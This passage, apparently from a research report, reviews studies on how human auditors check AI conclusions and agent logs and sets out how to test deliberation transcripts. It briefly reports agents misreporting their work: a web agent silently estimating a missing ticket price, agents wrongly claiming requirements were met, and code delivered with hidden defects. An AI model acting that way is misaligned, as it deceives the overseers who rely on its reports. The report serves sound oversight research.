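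Across all meals, people found the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. These averages imply that when the AI was right, forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67%. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, the same changes would lower overall accuracy by two or three percentage points.

People found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64). They also liked and trusted these designs slightly less, though not significantly. People who liked or trusted the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so an organisation that chooses a layout by user satisfaction may choose a bad one.

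Buçinca and colleagues also found that forcing helped some people more than others. Among people who enjoy effortful thinking, it raised the share of fully correct answers when the AI was wrong from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. But both groups gained about equally on the simpler measure of finding the right ingredient (8% to 29% and 9% to 26%).

An auditor's unaided answer is useful because people and models make somewhat different mistakes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions relevant to AI safety. People's errors correlated with models' errors at 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of Claude Sonnet and Gemini. A person may therefore catch a mistake that a second model would repeat, if they form their view before reading either model's answer.

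People don't always keep the answer they write down, though. In the experiments by Tsuchiya and Baba, people answered first and then had to identify the features behind each AI's advice, but they usually gave up a right answer when three AI advisers all contradicted them. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis scored no higher than those who saw it first.

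### Hiding the verdict

A designer could also show the panel's reasoning without its conclusion. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested this with 400 people, who each answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. One group saw ordinary advice, the second also saw a reminder to verify it, the third saw uncertain words highlighted, and the fourth saw the reasoning without the final answer.

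The table covers logic questions on which the advice differed from the person's first answer.

| Form of advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 44% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 63% |

With ordinary advice, people adopted 56% of the wrong answers after already committing to a different one. Leaving out the final answer made them reject significantly more wrong advice. They also followed correct advice less often, but on the logic questions that drop could be due to chance.

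If both changes are real, their value depends on how often the AI is right when it disagrees with the auditor. If it is right in 90 of every 100 disagreements, leaving out its answer would lead the auditor to reject about 2 more wrong answers and 7 more right ones. Leaving it out would then be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer were nearly four times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

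The loss was clearer with the jars, where Bo and colleagues removed the last step of the calculation. The share of helpful advice that people followed fell from 91% to 67%, while the share of unhelpful advice they rejected rose from 15% to 43%. These figures count any move towards the AI's estimate as following it. The time people spent on the advice, relative to the time they had spent on their first answer, also nearly doubled.

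The reminder was the only format that significantly improved the balance between following right and wrong advice, and only on the logic questions. It is easy to add, but the result is based on two questions, and the researchers expect people to start ignoring a permanent warning.

Listing several possible answers also avoids announcing a verdict. In one part of the study by Shi and colleagues, people saw up to three answers from Claude Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason but no ranking or confidence score. The researchers used the most common answer in each group of three people. On questions that Sonnet had answered wrongly by itself, the groups' accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with the list. On questions that Sonnet had answered correctly, it rose by 7.3 points. On one set of tasks, the groups' accuracy at recognising detailed unsafe plans fell from 89.7% to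 81.2%.

Hiding the ranking did not stop people from preferring Sonnet's top answer. When that answer was wrong and another on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on deception questions and 16% on values questions. The researchers did not design the comparison between helped and unhelped groups to establish cause, so differences between the groups may explain part of the drop.

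*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found no such harm from showing people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers with explanations. On questions where the model was least confident, accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 points where the AI was right and a statistically inconclusive 5.3 points where it was wrong, so people benefited mainly by adopting correct suggestions. Both studies took all the alternatives from one model. A panel of models might offer a more varied list, but neither study tested one.

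### Long records and short summaries

The council built by Wu and colleagues produced nearly 12,000 words of notes and answer, which an auditor reading 240 words a minute would need about 50 minutes to read. The debates that helped judges in the study by Khan and colleagues were 900 words long and would take less than four minutes, so they are weak evidence that records 13 times as long would help auditors.

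The best evidence on long records comes from people checking AI agents, which carry out tasks by searching websites, running code and editing files. An agent's log lists its actions with commentary, so, like a deliberation transcript, it is long and mixes evidence with explanation. But it usually records only one system, with no other system raising objections.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, people could see the agent's full log, with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket, so it estimated one, and only three people noticed.

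In the second study, people saw a shorter display instead of the log, though they could still open the log. They recognised 39% of wrong results with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They also took longest with the checklist, at almost nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for the other displays. Each percentage comes from only 23 judgments. Each display was also tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

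People who accepted wrong results often said the agent's steps seemed sensible. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable". A flowchart may encourage this mistake by showing that the agent visited the right website without showing that it misread the page. A synthesis that describes how a panel debated and converged could have the same effect.

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with the full log and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Accuracy was 77% with this display and 73% with the ordinary log, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Judging from the published averages, people caught 13 of 24 wrong results with each display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from people rejecting fewer correct results, with two rejected using the ordinary log and none using the new display.

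People found errors somewhat faster with the new display. But when they missed an error, their average confidence was 4.82 out of 7, compared with 3.64 with the ordinary log. The checklist may have contributed to this higher confidence because the researchers filled it in from the agent's own account, so readers saw a green tick even if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement. A synthesis based only on the models' own accounts could mislead an auditor in the same way.

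These studies compared displays and did not vary the length of the record. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) did compare lengths, but with existing AI checkers, which identified the critical mistake in 35% to 50% of short agent records and less than 15% of long ones. People may also do worse on long records because their attention fades. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a small study in which four software engineers paid less attention as a task went on.

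Mistakes that leave no visible sign are a problem however long the analysis is. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people worked on programming tasks with an agent that sometimes failed openly and sometimes delivered code with a hidden defect. They were often highly confident even when they missed the hidden defect. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar (2026) found that professional developers sometimes treat passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct.

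### Aligning and colouring several answers

Comparison tools shorten a set of answers to the same question by matching the passages that cover the same point. They may become popular, since 93% of the 383 people surveyed in *LLMartini* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) said they already used two or more models. The LLMartini system sends a question to up to four models (ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Doubao and Gemini). If the answers differ greatly, it shows them side by side. Otherwise it merges them into one text, with a different colour for passages that only one model wrote. Where models say different things about the same point, the reader can switch between versions.

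In a test with 18 people, tasks took an average of 2.6 minutes with LLMartini and 3.4 minutes when people switched between separate chat windows. LLMartini also had a lower workload score (41 versus 60 out of 100) and a higher usability score (76 versus 50).

The study did not measure error detection. It counted a task as complete when the participant was satisfied with the merged answer, whether or not the answer was correct. The paper's discussion mentions an improved error rate, but its results don't include one.

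LLMartini leaves passages uncoloured when several models agree, partly to signal that they are reliable, so an error shared by all the models would look reliable and could be harder to notice. Some participants used the merged passages as a "quality filter". Others noticed that merging long answers could drop details, so they went back to the originals.

An auditor could also use the same alignment to check a few of the uncoloured passages against a source, as well as the coloured ones. Without a test that plants known errors in both kinds of passage, we can't tell whether the colours help people find mistakes or mainly save them time.

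### Evidence before argument

The strongest case for putting evidence first comes from *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study in which online workers judged whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker had already searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and reached a verdict. The researchers sampled it 50 times and used the share of samples that agreed as its confidence. They focused on 280 sentences with confidence of 62% or less.

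On these sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and unaided people 69.3%. Nine other groups, averaging about 72 people each, saw different parts of the AI's work.

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results and selected quotations | More accurate than unaided people | No measurable difference |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | More accurate | Less accurate |
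| Verdict and confidence score | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Verdict alone | More accurate | No significant difference |
| Two full analyses with opposite verdicts | No measurable difference | No measurable difference |

Search results with quotations were the only display that significantly raised overall accuracy, from 69.3% for unaided people to 73.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but lowered it enough when the AI was wrong to cancel out the benefit. In the published figures, quotations raised accuracy by 8 points when the AI was right, from 71.3% to 79.3%. This gain may be too high, because the unaided figures for when the AI was right and when it was wrong imply an average of about 67%, below the reported 69.3%.

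Of these displays, the two opposing analyses are most like a deliberation transcript, although one model wrote both and neither addresses the other. They prevented overreliance but gave no benefit, and people did significantly better with the quotations alone. This fits the finding that verified quotations accounted for much of the value of debates about hidden stories.

Jain and colleagues also tested a procedure that accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and otherwise used a majority vote among people who had seen the quotations. It was right on 91.3% of all 1,918 sentences, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 89.3% for the same procedure when the voters had no help. Practice may explain some of the two-point gain over the version with unaided voters, because the people with quotations worked later and could have taken part before.

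This procedure saves a great deal of work because people check only 15% of the sentences. But the published accuracies imply that about 125 of the AI's 236 errors were in sentences it was confident about, which nobody checked. An organisation that sends an auditor only a panel's disagreements would likewise miss the errors the panel agreed on.

The benefit of quotations also disappeared with practice. By a later round, people's unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and showing the full analysis with its verdict and confidence score now made people less accurate. A layout that helps new auditors may therefore be useless or harmful to experienced ones.

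These experiments removed the argument instead of delaying it, so they don't show whether reading the evidence first protects an auditor from a misleading argument read afterwards. In the vaccine-fridge example, the charity could show its auditor the temperatures on page 14 and those in the clinics, ask for a judgment, and only then reveal what the models concluded. Showing the evidence without the argument and asking for a judgment first each have some support, but someone still has to select the evidence, and a panel that overlooked page 14 would leave it out.

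| Choice | Evidence | Cost | Tested with several models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first, wait or ask for advice | Overreliance fell from 64% to 48% (Buçinca and colleagues) | Seems more complex; probably loses some right advice | Not compared with other orders |
| Leave out the final answer | Rejection of wrong advice rose from 44% to 63% on logic questions (Bo and colleagues) | More time; less use of right advice | No |
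| List unranked alternatives | Accuracy where the AI was wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6% (Shi, Christ and colleagues) | Fewer AI errors corrected | No |
| Add a linked checklist to a long log | 13 of 24 errors caught with or without it (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | More confidence in missed errors | No |
| Merge answers and colour differences | Tasks took 2.6 minutes instead of 3.4 (*LLMartini*) | Can lose details; error detection unmeasured | Yes |
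| Show evidence without a verdict | Accuracy on hard sentences rose from 69.3% to 73.3% (Jain and colleagues) | Benefit disappeared with practice | No |

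## How can an organisation test whether transcripts help its own auditors?

Researchers have tested most of these layouts with only one AI, so an organisation that wants to know whether deliberation transcripts help its auditors will have to run its own experiment. In that experiment, the auditors judge AI conclusions that the organisers know to be right or wrong, and different groups of auditors see different amounts of the panel's work.

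### What the nearest studies tested

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have given human auditors all four formats worth comparing: an answer alone, one model's explanation, separate answers from several models, and a full deliberation transcript.

The study closest in design is *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026). It asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined a car's photographs with its specifications. Some people saw only the combined advice, while others also saw what the AI had concluded from each source. Half of each group also received written explanations. The AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its two conclusions agreed, so agreement did not indicate correctness. People who could see that the conclusions agreed followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong, but seeing a disagreement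 did not change their decisions. Explanations raised accuracy, but possibly only by making people follow the AI more often.

Three other studies each covered some of the four formats.

| | Answer alone | One explanation | Separate answers | Exchange between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Two parts of one AI | No |
| Palod and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
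| Tsuchiya and Baba | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Carro and colleagues | No | For an assigned answer | No | Debate with assigned sides |

Developers are also building records for auditors without testing them on auditors. *BoardroomAI* (Manivannan, 2026) describes a panel that logs every objection and whether it was answered, so that a person can inspect the decision. The evaluation used only generated cases and left human comprehension and reliance to future studies. A researcher quoted in Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) says the effectiveness of human oversight "tends to get assumed instead of being tested".

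### Collecting the conclusions

The organisers can start with questions from their own past work that now have known answers, such as contract disputes a court has settled. They run the panel on these questions and save the opening answers, the discussion and the conclusion. Some conclusions will be wrong, and these natural errors are the most useful test material because they resemble the ones auditors will meet.

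If there are too few errors, the organisers can plant more. Changing a figure in a finished transcript is risky, because the original figure may still appear in another speech and reveal the error. A safer method is to give the models an altered document, let them discuss it, and then give the auditors the original. The organisers can alter every model's copy to make a unanimous error likely, or only one copy to make a disagreement likely.

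In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in the output of an AI that scored teaching videos. The AI was one model playing three specialised roles, which divided the work without debating it. Twelve experts first scored 12 videos alone, then saw the AI's scores and reasons and rated how far they agreed. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 29% of the planted errors that were two points off on the five-point scale and 55% of those four points off, so whoever runs such a test can make auditors look better or worse by choosing the size of the errors.

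Planted errors may also be easier to catch than natural ones. Dong and colleagues kept only those an expert could verify from the video, discarding 8 of 34. An organisation should therefore report results for the two kinds separately. It should also score the auditor's final decision to accept or reject the AI's work. The experts rarely changed their own scores after seeing a planted error, but those who had scored correctly had no reason to, so the revision rate is weak evidence of whether they would have approved the AI's work.

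Planting errors can change how people search. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 160 students look for a rare T or O among similar letters. When the researchers added trials that always contained the same target, the students became better at finding that target but no better at finding the other. By the same logic, auditors who keep seeing planted wrong dates may start looking for wrong dates and still miss omitted clauses. Planting several kinds of error reduces this problem.

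### Four groups

The organisers then assign auditors at random to one of the four formats. Every group judges the same conclusions and gets the same warning that the AI is usually but not always right.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| One explanation against the answer alone | The effect of more text |
| Separate answers against one explanation of similar length | The effect of more models |
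| Full transcript against separate answers | The effect of the models' discussion |

The second comparison works only if the lengths match. Three answers normally contain more text than one, so the organisers could ask the single model for a longer explanation. In the third comparison, the separate answers should be the ones that open the transcript, so that the groups differ only in whether they see the discussion.

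Batra and colleagues found that discussion can make models more likely to agree on a wrong answer. The organisers should therefore record how often the panel is wrong with and without discussion, and keep that result separate from how well auditors judge a given conclusion.

The single explanation should come from open consultancy, in which a model argues for the answer it chose itself. A consultant that had to defend a wrong answer half the time would make the transcript look more useful by comparison. Recchia and colleagues recommend open consultancy as a baseline in *Confirmation bias*. They knew of no public test with human judges in which an oversight method had beaten a leading model acting as an open consultant. To keep the conclusion the same for every group, the organisers can take the explanation from a panel member that reached that conclusion before the discussion began.

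The organisers should also report the deference baseline, which they can calculate without any auditors. Otherwise, an organisation could welcome a rise in accuracy from 74% to 79% without noticing that accepting every AI conclusion would have scored 80%.

The organisers also need a rule for reading time. If every group gets ten minutes per conclusion, auditors with only a short answer can spend the rest of the time checking sources, which is a fair alternative to reading a transcript. If auditors can take as long as they like, the organisers should report how long each group takes. Suppose auditors take 4 minutes per conclusion with the answer alone and catch 40% of errors, and take 12 minutes with a transcript and catch 55%. For 150 conclusions, 30 of them wrong, auditors with transcripts would catch 4.5 more errors and spend 20 more hours.

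Accepting and rejecting an AI conclusion should also take equal effort, because people correct fewer AI mistakes when correcting takes extra work. *Bias in the Loop* found that attitudes to AI predicted performance better than anything else it measured, which is a good reason to choose at random which auditors get transcripts instead of letting enthusiasts volunteer.

### How many auditors

Suppose auditors now catch 40% of wrong conclusions and the organisation wants to be able to detect a rise to 55%. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of this size, the number of judgments of wrong conclusions needed in each group is

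*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error detection rates. Here that gives 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.2475) ÷ 0.0225, or about 170.

This formula treats every judgment as independent, but a careful auditor will tend to catch many errors and a careless one few. The intraclass correlation, *ρ*, measures how alike one person's judgments are. If each auditor judges *m* wrong conclusions, the organisers should multiply *n* by

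1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*.

If each auditor judges ten wrong conclusions and the correlation is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9. The group then needs about 323 judgments, or 33 auditors.

| Rise in error detection to be found | Independent judgments per group | With *ρ* = 0.1 | Auditors per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 50% | 385 | 731 | 74 |
| 40% to 55% | 170 | 323 | 33 |
| 40% to 60% | 94 | 179 | 18 |

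If one conclusion in five is wrong, each auditor has to read 50 conclusions to see ten errors. At ten minutes per conclusion, that takes each auditor more than eight hours. Four groups of 33 would require 132 auditors. A smaller organisation could compare transcripts with only its current format, which would require two groups, or 66 auditors.

Palod and colleagues tested 25 people per format, with four wrong answers per person. By the same formulas, a study of that size can reliably detect only differences in error detection of about 22 percentage points or more. The largest difference they observed was 11 points.

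The calculation also leaves out differences between questions. In *Confirmation bias*, questions varied much more than people did (standard deviations of 0.85 and 0.29 on a log-odds scale). If all the auditors see the same ten wrong conclusions, the result may depend on those ten. Suppose the transcript's benefit varies between questions with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The chance of detecting an average benefit of 15 points then falls from 80% to about 55%. Drawing each auditor's ten conclusions from a pool of 60 raises it to about 75%.

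### When errors are rare

An auditor who encounters an error in every fifth conclusion may be more alert than one who encounters an error once a month. Studies of visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image, have measured this effect many times.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches where at most 30% of images contained a target with searches where about half did. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to say that nothing was there, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. In some earlier experiments they describe, people missed 30% to 40% of targets when targets were rare, up from 10%. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the average effect may be too high.

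Signal detection theory shows how people can miss more without becoming less able. It measures that ability, called sensitivity, as

*z*(error detection rate) − *z*(false alarm rate),

where the false alarm rate is the share of right conclusions that the auditor rejects, and *z* converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose auditors in a test catch 55% of errors and reject 20% of right conclusions, which is a sensitivity of 0.97. Back at work, where errors are rare, they become less willing to object and reject only 5% of right conclusions. With the same sensitivity, they will now catch only about 25% of errors.

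Checking identity documents is closer to auditing because it ends in accepting or rejecting. In *You shall not pass*, people made more mistakes on whichever kind of case was rarer, even when it made up 20% of the total. A test in which one conclusion in five is wrong may therefore make auditors a little too accepting, and real work could make them more so if wrong conclusions are rarer there.

Boredom may be part of the cause. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays, and regularly asked whether their minds had been on the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when the letter was rare. Reading an argument for ten minutes is very different from scanning letters for a few seconds, so nobody knows how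 large the effect is for transcripts. A long transcript could make readers' minds wander more, while a prominent objection might regain a bored reader's attention.

In the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, feedback after every case strengthened the bias against reporting a target. Auditors seldom learn straight away whether they were right, so the organisers should withhold feedback until the test is over.

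Testing at the real error rate takes a lot of auditors' time. If one conclusion in 50 is wrong, each auditor would have to read 500 to come across ten errors. A practical compromise is to run the main test with one error in five, then plant occasional errors in ordinary work for several months, withdrawing them before anyone acts on them. Becker and colleagues describe a similar system already used in airports, called Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags. Screeners who miss too many have to retrain.

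### Which result should end the use of transcripts

Suppose the four groups produce the results below. The panel is right 80% of the time, so an auditor who accepted every conclusion would score 80%.

| | Answer alone | One explanation | Separate answers | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error detection rate | 40% | 36% | 50% | 25% |
| Right conclusions rejected | 15% | 10% | 16% | 8% |
| Accuracy | 76% | 79% | 77% | 79% |
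| Two auditors reach the same verdict | 70% | 76% | 68% | 81% |
| Average confidence | 62% | 70% | 64% | 80% |
| Auditors who found the material helpful | – | 75% | 70% | 90% |

The transcript group has the highest confidence, agreement and satisfaction, and ties for the best accuracy, but it catches the fewest errors. Its agreement is higher because its members accept more conclusions, both correct and incorrect. The group given separate answers has the lowest agreement but catches twice as many errors as the transcript group.

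Real studies have produced parts of this pattern. In the study by Palod and colleagues, readers detected errors least often with the explanation they found most helpful. Dong and colleagues treat greater agreement among their experts as evidence that the AI helped. Agreement rose from 0.38 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. But experts who all move towards the same AI score will agree more even when that score is wrong.

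The organisation in the example should drop transcripts. If missing an error is much worse than rejecting a correct conclusion, separate answers are better. Otherwise, accepting every conclusion or using a single explanation does less harm. More generally, transcripts are worth using only if they beat both open consultancy and separate answers after the organisation has weighed errors caught against false alarms at its real error rate and counted the reading time.

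If a test with 33 auditors per group measured a rise of 3 percentage points in error detection, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −7.5 to 13.5 points. This unclear result would not prove that transcripts are useless. But if the organisation had decided beforehand that only a rise of at least 15 points would justify the extra reading, it would have enough evidence to stop using them, because the whole interval is below 15 points.
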